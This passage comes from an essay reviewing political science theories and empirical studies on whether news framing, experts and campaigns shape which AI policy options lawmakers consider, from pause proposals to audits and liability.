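In board room politics, as Schiff summarises it, bureaucratic elites make the decisions, industries capture their regulators, and citizens take little part. In operating room politics, the public is paying attention, which gives politicians a reason to act, but they presumably still need specialists to tell them how.

Pepper Culpepper's book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* applies a similar idea to hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. He compared the takeover rules in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands and found that the managers of large firms got the rules they preferred in all four, often against substantial political opposition. In the book's chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper (2010) summarizes the main finding as "business power goes down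 as political salience goes up". By salience he means an issue's importance to the average voter relative to other political issues.

*Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, lists several advantages that managers have while salience is low. Legislators and reporters defer to their expertise, and managers get seats on the committees that write the rules. For example, the Dutch Peters Committee, which set out in 1997 to produce a voluntary corporate governance code, was chaired by a former chief executive and had no union members. Dutch companies then ignored most of its 40 recommendations. Scholars of corporate finance treat this as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper points out that managers kept their takeover defences, which was what they wanted most.

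No rival frame crowded out stricter rules in that case, since hardly anyone was watching. Culpepper's finding is also a problem for the view that extinction warnings are a sales pitch. If companies get their way when voters aren't paying attention, executives who warn that AI may kill everyone are giving up an advantage. Critics who hold that view could reply that the public follows particular issues rather than whole fields. Executive pay became a prominent public issue while takeover rules got little attention, although both belong to corporate governance. Voters could similarly worry about extinction and still leave the companies to write the audit standards.

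### Who picks the problem and who drafts the answer

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon distinguished the agenda, meaning the problems that officials take seriously, from the alternatives, meaning the solutions they choose among. A visible group, including the president, prominent members of Congress and the media, affects the agenda. A hidden group of academics, civil servants, congressional staff and other specialists drafts the alternatives. Kingdon thought the media mattered little even to the agenda. According to a study guide by SuperSummary, the media came up as important in only 26 percent of the interviews, and mostly reported what government was already doing.

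On this account, news coverage could make AI a higher priority without favouring licensing over liability. When a problem suddenly gets attention, specialists offer the solutions they have ready. Wolfe and colleagues cite the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which gave environmental and fishing advocates an opening to get oil pollution laws revised. A surge in stories about AI causing human extinction could help a liability bill in the same way, if somebody had already drafted one. These openings are usually short, and Kingdon thought most closed before anyone used them. A call to "slow down" without a drafted bill might therefore achieve less than a dull bill that is ready for a vote.

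Wolfe and colleagues doubt that the media's role is so small. Kingdon's interviewees were as likely to be the sources of news stories as the targets, so they may not have noticed the influence of coverage that quoted them. Journalists can also affect the alternatives by stressing some aspects of a problem, which makes some solutions look more feasible than others. For example, export controls seem an obvious response if AI is presented as a weapon, as does liability if it is presented as a faulty product.

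### When an accepted image breaks

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave the media a larger role. They studied policy monopolies, closed circles of officials and companies that control an issue for years, helped by a favourable public image. *Understanding Public Policy* (Cairney, 2011) describes a few participants in such a circle making small changes to what they have already agreed.

Baumgartner and Jones's main example is American nuclear power. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their 1993 book, they recall that in 1955 Americans expected atomic electricity to be "too cheap to meter". Two decades later, after billions of dollars of spending, Americans considered it dangerous. The industry's opponents had also taken the issue to other congressional committees and the courts, which were less friendly to nuclear power. Pesticides followed a similar course. In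 1957, Department of Agriculture officials were so confident of eradicating the fire ant that the government sprayed virtually the entire South from the air. By the late 1970s, people associated pesticides with cancer and toxic waste.

Baumgartner and Jones also found that every policy has competing images but that public attention tends to focus on one at a time. Of these theories, theirs most supports the idea that one frame crowds out another. But a dominant image doesn't determine the policy. No politician defends drug abuse or child abuse, two of their other cases, yet governments could still choose anything from education and treatment to prison. If everyone came to see AI as dangerous, Congress would still have to choose between audits, liability and a pause.

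The Trump administration's turn in spring 2026 towards reviewing AI models before release looks a little like a policy monopoly breaking. But in Frazier's account, test results prompted the turn, so news coverage may have spread the new policy image without creating it.

### Advice from specialists who agree

Other researchers think networks of experts have the most influence on technical policy. Haas (1992) calls these networks "epistemic communities" in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject. Their members share principles, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Officials who face a complex problem and don't know what to do turn to them for advice.

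According to the *Introduction*, these specialists also frame the issue for debate, propose policies and help governments identify their own interests. A frame can therefore reach a minister in a briefing paper without appearing in a newspaper, and content analysis of news coverage would miss it. Researchers applying Haas's theory would look for connections like the fellowship that placed an AI adviser with Senator Heinrich.

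The evidence for the theory has a serious gap. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observes that most research had focused narrowly on groups of scientists and single cases. A detailed study of one treaty can show that scientists shaped it, but not how often officials ignore scientists.

### News that follows officials

W. Lance Bennett's indexing hypothesis holds that journalists at leading news organisations match the range of opinions they report to the range among officials with the power to affect the outcome. Narrow coverage would then result from narrow debate in government, whereas critics of AI coverage usually assume that the coverage narrows the debate. Entman's Gulf War example, in which negotiation vanished from the news because no leader argued for it, fits the hypothesis well.

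Bennett (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States*, tested the idea on *New York Times* coverage of President Reagan's effort to fund the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. From January 1983 to October 1986, the newspaper's news reports contained 889 opinions on the policy, including 604 from the US government and only 139 from Americans outside it. Opposition averaged almost 60 percent in Harris polls, but the news reports referred to polls just 30 times.

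For three years, a majority in the House of Representatives resisted military aid. In the spring of 1986, the White House began accusing vulnerable members of being soft on communism, and the House reversed itself. Opposition from Congress fell from 19 to 5 percent of all opinions in the *Times* between one period and the next. Opposition on the paper's opinion pages also dropped to its lowest levels, although three regular columnists went on criticising the policy. Over 17 periods, the correlation between opposition in Congress and opposition on the opinion pages was 0.63 on one measure and 0.76 on another.

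These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because Bennett measured opposition in Congress by counting it in the *Times*'s news reports. He was comparing one part of the paper with another, and opposition in both could have fallen if the editors had lost interest in Nicaragua. The higher correlation also uses percentages that divide both kinds of opposition by the same total, which can make them rise and fall together. But the House did reverse its vote, and the paper's opposition faded just when scrutiny from the press would have been most useful.

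Bennett expected indexing to work most consistently on military decisions, foreign affairs, trade and the economy as a whole, so it should explain the race with China better than any other AI frame. It fits the rest of AI coverage less well. Vicsek and colleagues found that journalists cite companies far more often than politicians, so reporters on AI may be indexing to the industry instead. If so, an AI slowdown became a major news topic in September 2026 partly because chief executives and their own researchers were arguing about it in public.

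The hypothesis is hard to refute because Bennett also allows for outside voices in the news when officials are in disarray. The best test is timing. If newspapers start explaining liability only after someone introduces a liability bill, they are following officials. Earlier stories would suggest that they aren't, although reporters may have heard about the bill in advance.

### How news could still reach officials

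None of these theories rules out a direct effect of news on officials. Wolfe and colleagues think coverage does very little to change what members of Congress believe but a good deal to change what they pay attention to. In their best example, American public concern about crime fell throughout the 1970s as economic worries took over, but the media and Congress kept paying attention to it. Federal spending on crime then began a long rise in the mid-1980s. Journalists and legislators apparently kept each other interested without continued public alarm. But Wolfe's earlier research suggests that the influence of coverage is limited, since it affected how quickly bills became law but had no direct effect on whether they passed.

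Officials may also act on how they think the news affects other people. Albert Gunther and Douglas Storey called this "the influence of presumed influence" in 2003, after studying a radio drama aimed at health workers in Nepal. Ordinary listeners who thought the programme had influenced the health workers expected better treatment from them.

Cohen, Tsfati and Sheafer (2008), in *The Influence of Presumed Media Influence in Politics*, apply the idea to politicians. They argue that politicians do much of what they do because they believe the media are powerful and therefore want to be in the news. According to Tal-Or, Cohen and colleagues (2010), the usual problem with such studies is that they are correlational. A politician who already loves publicity might come to believe that it works, rather than seeking it because of that belief.

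In an experiment, Tal-Or and colleagues gave Israeli students a news story about a coming sugar shortage. They told some students that it would run on the front page and others that it would run in an inside supplement. The front-page group thought the story would influence the public more, and students who expected more influence were more willing to buy sugar themselves. A student who doubted the story could still sensibly stock up if she thought everyone else would believe it.

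A senator could reason similarly about AI. If she sees that a post about extinction has 100 million views, she may assume that her voters are terrified and back a pause, even if their feelings have barely changed. Or she may drop a bill on audits because she thinks nobody cares about them any more, although most Americans would tell a pollster that they want independent safety standards. In both cases, coverage has affected policy without affecting public opinion, so experiments on ordinary readers, such as Hoes and Gilardi's, would not detect the effect.

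### What each account predicts for AI

| Account | Who settles policy | What news coverage can do | What to expect on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider politics | Companies and regulators, while few voters care | Draw voters in and weaken the insiders | Companies get the rules they want until a particular rule becomes a public issue |
| Visible and hidden actors | Politicians pick the problem and specialists draft the answers | Raise AI's priority, at most | Extinction stories help whichever bills are ready, including bills on liability or audits |
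| Policy monopolies | A closed circle, while one image of the issue holds | Spread a rival image | Little change for years, then a burst of new policy when AI's image turns from progress to danger |
| Expert networks | Officials, advised by specialists who agree | Very little | Policy follows the specialists' shared view, whatever newspapers print |
| Indexing | Officials | Repeat the options that powerful officials are debating | Stories about liability follow liability bills |
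| Presumed influence | Officials, who guess what the news does to voters | Change the guesses | Lawmakers respond to a wave of coverage even when polls stay flat |

Only two of the accounts, presumed influence and insider politics, give news coverage much power to remove a policy option from the agenda or restore it without officials or experts acting first. In insider politics, the coverage has to interest voters before it has that power. The accounts can each be true of a different stage of policymaking. For instance, officials might react to a front page because they fear voters, and then ask specialists to draft a bill.

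The events of September 2026 give some support to the theory of presumed influence. Senators Cruz and Sanders responded within about two days of Coxon's post, before pollsters had time to measure any change in opinion, and later polls found little change. But the senators may not have been thinking about voters at all, and Cruz, at least, sounded frightened himself.

### Whether AI policy has left the insider stage

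*Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff, 2022), which predates ChatGPT, concluded that the American AI agenda was still mainly expert-driven. AI policy got much more publicity in 2023, but not much more public involvement. That autumn, the Senate's majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held a series of forums on AI for senators, executives, academics and campaigners. Labour and civil rights groups attended, unlike the unions in the Dutch case, but the forums were closed to the press and voters couldn't watch.

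Since then, the industry has lost some public fights. Large technology companies wanted a moratorium on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In early 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed dozens of data centres. Both episodes fit Culpepper's claim that business loses power as more people pay attention, although much of the opposition to the moratorium came from governors and other state officials rather than ordinary voters.

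There is also a strong case that AI policy has not fully left the insider stage. Before Coxon's resignation, few voters named AI as a top issue, so its salience was low by Culpepper's definition. View counts and front-page coverage aren't salience in his sense. Wolfe and colleagues admit that policy scholars often used to equate media attention with public attention, and call such assumptions naive at best. The White House accord of September 2026 was also a voluntary agreement between the government and a few companies, much closer to the Peters Committee than to a public hearing.

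It makes more sense to ask the question about each policy separately. People can see data centres from the road, which makes them salient and fairly easy to understand, so they belong in Gormley's hearing room. Whether to slow AI down had probably reached the operating room by September 2026. The definition of a "frontier model" and the qualifications of an auditor are still in the board room, and may stay there even if many people read about extinction. On those subjects, lobbyists and drafters are more likely than headline writers to have left out a policy option.

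*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) gives a further reason to expect change. Business gets its way quietly when officials defer to expertise and companies agree with each other, and Culpepper thinks populist politics has weakened both conditions. Large firms now lobby more on their own and less through associations, so a government can play them off against each other. Once British banks knew that harsh reforms were coming after the financial crisis, he writes, they concentrated on their own interests instead of defending their common ones. Governments might also be able to play AI companies off against each other if the companies disagree about licensing or a slowdown.

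### What happens when the experts disagree

Haas's theory applies only when specialists share beliefs about cause and effect, and AI researchers disagree about the most important one. Hubinger takes the possibility of extinction within a decade seriously, while other researchers consider such warnings a distraction. This disagreement continued even after the summer's agent hacks.

Experts can still have influence despite disagreement on this scale. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, studied the American specialists whose ideas helped make nuclear arms control possible. They belonged to several factions but had enough in common to stand together against intellectual and political rivals. AI's factions may have a similar overlap, since researchers worried about bias and researchers worried about extinction can both support outside audits. On this view, although a pause makes a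 better headline, audits should do better among officials because more factions support them.

Where no such overlap exists, officials must decide whose advice to take, and the news may influence their choice. Ian Hogarth's appointment to lead Britain's AI taskforce, soon after his "God-like AI" column, may be an example, though he was already a well-known AI investor. An official who has just read that AI is a weapon will probably call different experts from one who has read that it is a faulty product, and may never hear about the policies other experts would have proposed.

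## What has been shown to move lawmakers on AI?

Researchers have tested a few ways the press, the public and experts might influence lawmakers on AI. Congress talks about AI more in weeks when the press and interested members of the public do. State legislators respond about as much to stories as to expert information, and how a sponsor describes a problem can decide what stays in a bill. But nobody has yet shown that a news frame kept lawmakers from considering a policy option. Most of the data also come from before ChatGPT, when AI was much less familiar in politics.

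### Tweets from Congress, the public and the press

Schiff ran the most detailed test of whether the press, the public and Congress follow one another on AI. He compared the same *New York Times* articles he sorted by frame, from 2017 to 2019, with 4.9 million public tweets tagged #AI and about 1.1 million tweets on all subjects from members of Congress. Only 1,477 of the congressional tweets were about AI, and slightly over half of the members who tweeted never mentioned it.

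Two numbers that both grow over three years will seem related even if they aren't. Schiff therefore used time-series models to remove long-term growth and examine what is left. In effect, a model uses recent weeks to predict how often Congress will tweet about AI this week, and the test is whether Congress tweets more than predicted when the public is unusually active. Suppose the model predicts seven tweets every week. If Congress sends nine in weeks when the public is unusually active and seven in the rest, their attention moves together. If the public is leading, the extra tweets from Congress should tend to come a little after the public's active weeks.

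The table shows how much more Congress tweeted, relative to its weekly baseline, when public tweets or *Times* articles were one standard deviation higher:

| More attention from | All AI | Innovation | Ethics | Competition between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | +22.4% | +20.2% | +13.1% (not significant) | +3.7% (not significant) |
| The *Times* | +13.1% | +18.0% | +13.6% (not significant) | +3.7% (not significant) |

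These are percentages of small numbers. Schiff puts the baseline at 6.66 AI tweets a week, so a rise of 22.4 percent means one or two more tweets a week from all of Congress. His total of 1,477 tweets implies a higher average of about 9.5 a week, which would make the increases for all AI tweets about 16 and 9 percent.

The results in the table also compare events within the same week, so they don't show which came first. When Schiff used only public tweets from earlier weeks, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. He thinks the public mainly influences Congress rather than the reverse, partly because a busy week in Congress went with only 2.4 percent more public tweets. But the statistical evidence for this link was as strong as for the one in the other direction. The percentages may differ because Congress's weekly count of about seven varies more, in percentage terms,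 than the public's count of 31,000.

A second type of model, which covers all three groups at once and includes the previous two weeks, supports him better. In this model, public tweets accounted for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI. Even this method can attribute to one group a shift that two groups shared in the same week.

Schiff's warning about outside events applies to all of these results. If a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, reporters, enthusiasts and senators may all write about it within days without having influenced one another. Since the public's tweets didn't follow *Times* coverage, his data also don't support the idea that newspapers influence Congress through the public.

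### Ethics and innovation in Congress

Over the three years, the share of Congress's AI tweets that used an ethics frame rose from almost none to about half, and the share that used a frame of competition between countries rose from almost none to about a quarter. Innovation was the most common frame overall and held fairly steady. So a dominant frame did not prevent two others from growing, at least in tweets by members of Congress.

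Only the innovation frame showed a statistically significant link, so Schiff suggests that policymakers may listen to the public and the press only when the subject is AI's economic benefits. If he is right, public concern about ethics would reach Congress and have no effect, which would be a form of crowding out. But the gap between ethics and innovation could easily be due to chance. The estimated link between the *Times* and Congress was about as large for ethics as for AI overall, and it probably missed significance because Congress sent only about two ethics tweets a week.

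Members of Congress began to talk more about ethics, but the public may not have been the cause, since the share of the public's tweets that were about ethics rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8. Experts and advocacy groups are plausible causes, but Schiff didn't measure their influence.

Schiff's study can't show whether tweets about extinction displaced tweets about problems like bias, because his keyword list for ethics covers both. The list includes "privacy", "bias" and "unemploy", but also "humanity", "threat" and "safe", so a tweet about biased hiring software and a tweet about machines wiping out humanity would both count as ethics. Schiff notes that a separate "AI safety" frame, which includes existential risk, has become more common since.

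Schiff's *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* found that broad statements about the ethics of AI often failed to become specific proposals. Schiff suggests that the proposals may have been technically difficult or conflicted with policymakers' values, or that agencies may have lacked the power to carry them out. If so, a policy can fail to appear even when its frame is widely used.

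### Whom lawmakers follow on other subjects

Schiff's finding seems to conflict with *Who Leads? Who Follows?* (Barberá et al., 2019), which studied 100 policy topics. By Schiff's account, *Who Leads? Who Follows?* found that the general public did not lead Congress's priorities, while more attentive groups, including each party's own supporters, had a modest influence. The two results may be compatible, because people who put #AI in a tweet are an attentive group. Schiff says they are likely to be younger, better educated and more often male than the population as a whole.

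CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) describes a study similar to Barberá's, but of state legislators, who have passed much of the American AI legislation. The study analyzed more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021. State lawmakers followed their constituents, especially politically engaged partisans, and they also followed Congress. Media in their own state had a moderate influence. National outlets such as CNN and Fox News had no substantial effect, and neither did Presidents Trump and Biden.

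If AI works like other subjects, a wave of extinction stories on national television should do little to change what state legislators work on, though the stories could still influence them through Congress. However, these studies measure attention by the topics of legislators' tweets. A legislator who tweets about AI twice as often may support the same bill as before, or no bill at all.

### Stories and facts by email

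Randomly assigning what lawmakers read avoids most of the problems with comparing weeks of tweets. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment from late 2021, in which the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each of the six versions of the email contained a story, expert information or, as a control, background on the think tank, and stressed either competition or ethics.

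One story was about growing rivalry between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The emails invited legislators to a webinar, and the researchers counted link clicks, registrations and attendance.

Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent, but the difference between the two was not meaningful. These are relative increases, so if 50 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control email, 64 would have engaged with expert information and 67 with a story. Part of the increase may have come from the links themselves, since a fact sheet or a story about AI is probably more tempting to open than an organisation's home page.

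Schiff and Schiff report that in 2021 the ethics frame engaged state legislators' offices as much as the economic one did, in both parties. Someone who wanted to talk about wrongful arrests could therefore get as much of a hearing as someone who wanted to talk about China. Offices engaged more in states that hadn't yet legislated on AI and in legislatures with more staff and resources.

However, each office got only one version of the email, so the experiment didn't test whether one story crowds out another. An office that would click on either story alone might ignore the one about the arrest if both arrived on the same morning. The experiment also didn't include a story about extinction. Clicks don't measure how legislators vote, and an aide may have clicked out of curiosity and never mentioned the story to the legislator.

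### How a bill loses a requirement

In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff asked why some early AI bills won support from both parties and others didn't. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, and followed AI laws through the legislatures of Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

In the survey, 76 percent of Democratic legislators and 70 percent of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67 percent of Democrats favoured formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Half of Democrats and under a fifth of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits. Only about 2 percent of the legislators who received the survey answered it, and they were probably the ones most interested in AI.

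The laws show what happened when legislators had to agree on a text:

| Law | Main problem its supporters described | What it required | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: software that assesses defendants before trial | Racial bias at first, then secrecy | Public access to documents and data | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019: AI analysis of video job interviews | Privacy and transparency | Notice and consent | Both parties |
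| Illinois, 2021: amendment on AI in hiring | Racial bias | Reports on applicants' race | Both parties, with some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Racial discrimination | Companies test their own systems and report | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Discrimination among several risks | A pause on new purchases by police and schools | Democrats and some Republicans |

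Idaho's law is the clearest example of one framing displacing another. The original bill required proof that the software was free of bias. In committee, one representative denied that there was any racial bias, and a spokesman for defence lawyers called it "a theoretical potential problem" compared with the unfairness of cash bail. The bill's Republican sponsor then began to stress that nobody could see inside the "black box". He amended the bill to require only transparency, and it passed without opposition.

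The bill therefore lost its requirement to prove an absence of bias as the transparency frame took over, but it isn't clear that this was crowding out as defined earlier. The bill had only narrowly got through committee, and might have failed if its supporters had kept talking about race. Some people also doubted that anyone could prove software free of bias. So the sponsor may have given up a requirement he couldn't have passed.

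Journalists don't seem to have caused the change. The head of a trade group for bail insurers was a central figure, and he helped draft and amend the bill. The group's members stood to lose business if software led courts to release more people without bail. But Jacobson and colleagues worked mainly from hearings, speeches and votes, so they could have missed influence from the press.

A weak policy can also hinder a stronger one. In Illinois, a Democratic representative argued that merely telling applicants about hiring software might do nothing about discrimination and give employers an excuse to keep using it. Two years later, some Republicans opposed a requirement to report applicants' race, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

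The Colorado laws suggest that moderate measures do not always do better than strict ones. A pause on buying facial recognition systems won more Republican votes than a rule that let insurers test themselves. Six academics supported the pause, and only two witnesses opposed it. At the earlier insurance hearings, ten industry associations faced twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups, and no academics testified. The academics may have helped the pause, but the bills also differed in other ways. For example, the pause mainly affected public agencies, while the insurance rule affected a large private industry.

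Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", or attaching a new issue to the existing policy area where it will be best received. They expect it to get harder as parties take positions on AI and company lobbying becomes more organised. They studied only bills that became law, so they couldn't examine proposals that failed because of a partisan frame, which are the cases a critic of crowding out would most want to see.

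### Briefings in person

The political scientist Adam Zelizer tested whether briefing legislators in meetings changes their support for bills. He ran the experiment in a Southern state legislature, on bills unrelated to the AI debate. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he explains that he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each of about 75 legislators four of them, chosen at random. The random assignment let him attribute differences in support to the briefings.

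He was fairly optimistic about lawmakers, concluding that they use the information they get. According to the Niskanen Center summary, they also take cues from their best-informed colleagues and follow when those colleagues change position. A policy that never appears in the news could spread through a legislature this way, starting with a few members who understand it.

The campaign group ControlAI has held briefings to warn British parliamentarians about extinction from AI. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that 125 members of the British and devolved legislatures had signed the group's statement by May 2026, after 16 months and over 160 meetings. The statement mentions the risk of extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. About 48.5 percent of politicians who hadn't already supported the campaign signed after a meeting.

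This is some of the only evidence on how lawmakers respond to the extinction-risk frame itself, but it has no control group. Politicians who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are probably more sympathetic than those who decline. A proper test would start with 200 members willing to meet, brief 100 of them chosen at random, and ask all 200 to sign. If 45 of those briefed signed and 20 of the others did, the briefings would have added 25 signatures rather than 45. lgonza and the co-author disclose that they belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

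Public pressure seems to have played a small part. ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, which the post estimates led to five to ten signatures. Roughly one in two politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. So a campaign can apparently win over many lawmakers without first changing what most voters think.

ControlAI also relies on experts when presenting the danger. In its *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, an adviser recommends citing the Nobel laureates and company heads who have warned of extinction instead of simply asserting that AI could cause it. An adviser from a small non-profit lacks the authority to make the claim alone.

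Signing a statement on extinction doesn't show that a politician has lost interest in other issues. To find out whether the briefings crowded out other policies, a researcher would have to ask the same politicians about bias, liability and jobs before and after them. A signature also commits them to very little. Fortune reported in July 2026 that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the House of Lords, was leading the parliamentary campaign. The MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI to prevent the development of superintelligence, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that bills of this type very rarely become law.

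Ministers have more power than backbenchers, and they meet far more often with industry. In official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. These meetings give companies many more chances to suggest which policies are realistic, though they don't prove influence.

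### Lawmakers and their staff since ChatGPT

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed hearings on AI oversight held by a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. Most participants represented the technology industry, and they told senators stories about AI's past, present and future. Leach's method can show which stories senators heard, but not whether those stories changed anyone's position.

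Ordinary citizens have had less opportunity to influence AI policy. George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025) describes research on public consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia. Fewer than 1 percent of citizens took part, and officials rarely explained whether the comments had affected their decisions.

Many lawmakers probably need outside help to understand AI. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44 percent of British MPs were optimistic about AI, but only 23 percent felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. Politicians who don't feel they understand these effects may be easier to persuade, though the survey didn't test this.

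The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57 percent of congressional aides polled in February 2026 wanted both federal and state rules on AI. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* adds that 37 percent wanted only federal rules, the approach Trump favours, and that the two parties' aides were closely aligned. On this question, at least, aides had not yet split along party lines as Jacobson and colleagues feared.

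In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey, only 11 percent of aides thought the current Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework, while 43 percent thought it was likely to pass protections for children online. A legislator with limited time might reasonably work on the children's bill, regardless of news coverage of AI. But these forecasts don't show why so few aides expected the AI framework to pass.

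None of these surveys varied what aides read or made them choose between policies. A conjoint experiment would make them choose, by showing them pairs of policy packages and asking which they prefer. If staff who liked both audits and a pause kept choosing packages with a pause over packages with audits, researchers could tell that they preferred the pause. *Elite-Public Perceptual Dynamics on AI Governance*, a conference paper from April 2026, applies this method to South Korean public servants and citizens.

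Lawmakers are also starting to get their information from AI itself. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,060 American federal policymakers and senior staff. In it, 27 percent said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent a year earlier, which put AI level with experts and web searches. A count of newspaper articles would not detect what chatbots tell them. An aide who asks a chatbot how to regulate AI may get an answer that leaves out liability, or one that explains it in a week when no newspaper has mentioned it.

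## Do calls to stop AI help or hurt moderate proposals?

People who want stricter rules on AI have argued for years about how much to ask for. Some campaign for a pause. Others lobby for audits or licensing and fear that the pause campaign will make their proposals look extreme too. Some make the opposite complaint, that modest proposals have crowded out the demand to stop.

### Asking for a pause openly

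The case for openly demanding a halt to AI development relies on the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can voice in public without seeming extreme. Politicians mostly stay inside this range. If campaigners keep demanding a halt, they may widen the range in that direction, which would put audits nearer the middle.

Holly Elmore, who organises the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *Overton window shift amnesia* (2026) that the window has already moved a long way. When she started, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was nearly impossible and that extinction was too weird for a mass movement. Three years later, the former Republican senator Mitt Romney was calling extinction risk the country's most urgent priority. By her account, the White House had also just used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable, which she counts as a partial pause.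 She thinks people underestimate how much can change because they soon forget how different their opinions used to be, as many did with gay marriage.

One of her examples is that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, approvingly shared an article saying that AI development should stop at once if the executives' direst warnings were true. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who thinks the warnings are nonsense could agree with the article's claim. And even if the range of acceptable policies has shifted, calls for a pause may not be the cause. Frazier credits test results with changing minds in the White House.

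Pause campaigners also want to shift the burden of proof from critics to companies, which would have to stop development until they could show that their models are safe. Licensing shifts the burden in much the same way, so a politician who accepts that principle may find licensing easier to accept.

### Why a pause might hurt audits

In *Press Play To Continue* (2026), Anton Leicht argues against a pause, addressing people who are very worried about catastrophe. He wrote it a week after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data centre construction. Support for such ideas comes largely from the populist left and right, and Leicht points out that other ideas with this kind of backing, such as caps on credit card interest, have had little success in Congress. For a moderate senator who wants to regulate AI, condemning the pause is an easy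 way to show that they are not hostile to technology.

That would hurt the proposal for a pause but might help proposals for audits. A senator who condemns the pause to promote her own audit bill is using the contrast that pause campaigners hope to create. Leicht might also benefit from this contrast, since his alternative plan starts with transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protections, then builds a market for independent assessors. He concedes that good policies usually need worse ones to be compared with.

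However, Leicht doubts that the contrast will work for AI, because it requires moderates who share the campaigners' goals but prefer gentler means. He says Democratic moderates such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman called the data centre bill "idiocy" and "China First" within hours, rather than offering a milder version. This part of his argument looks weaker now, because by December another Democratic senator had proposed requiring approval before release. It is unknown whether calls for a pause helped that proposal.

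Leicht also thinks half-measures are more dangerous with AI than with climate change. A law that cuts emissions a little still helps the climate, but a pause in the United States alone could send chips, money and researchers abroad, beyond the reach of American voters. He expects politicians in a hurry before an election to pass a domestic pause and leave a treaty for later. This is a good reason to fear a badly designed pause, but it hardly applies to audits, which can do some good in a single country.

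A more direct danger to audits is that opponents will refuse to distinguish them from a ban. If a group that has endorsed a pause lobbies for incident reporting, a company lobbyist can quote the endorsement and tell a senator that reporting is only the first step toward a pause. The group then spends its meetings defending its motives. Leicht warned in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that safety advocates would be unable to control a popular movement once they created one.

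Some people who want to slow AI think the main mistake is using the word "pause". They point to British campaigners against housebuilding, who usually ask for affordable homes that don't spoil the countryside rather than for a ban. The resulting conditions stop many homes from being built. AI campaigners could demand that companies prove their models safe. This would probably be easier to win support for, but if the real aim were a halt, opponents would be right to call the safety rules a disguised ban.

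### When modest proposals crowd out a halt

In 2023, AI companies began to adopt responsible scaling policies, voluntary documents that set out which safety measures a company needs before it builds or releases more capable models. Connor Leahy and a co-author identified only as Gabe attacked these policies that year in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They said many people in AI safety privately wanted all progress towards human-level AI to stop, but publicly praised scaling policies because a halt seemed infeasible. As a result, they said, when they called for a halt, people told them most of the field disagreed.

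They also complained that Dario Amodei had used his company's policy to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position. ARC, a research group, had presented its own version of the policy as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. If the Overton window argument is right that a demand to stop can make audits look mild, then a respectable voluntary policy can also make that demand look extreme.

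Leahy and Gabe call their colleagues' silence lying. One reader replied that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, as long as she doesn't hide her preference. Another suspected that many of those who stayed silent didn't believe AI progress should stop. If so, the scaling policies didn't keep them from calling for a halt, because they had never wanted one.

Alfour (2026) renews the complaint in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, saying that most policymakers have never heard of extinction risk from AI, and that policy organisations worry too much about respectability and the Overton window to tell them. He devised ControlAI's lobbying plan, and the group's success with British politicians gives his argument some support. But in the statement they signed, the politicians asked for binding regulation, a less radical demand than a halt.

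The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much support for a ban depends on the alternative. In June 2026, the institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies:

| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban on more powerful AI or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
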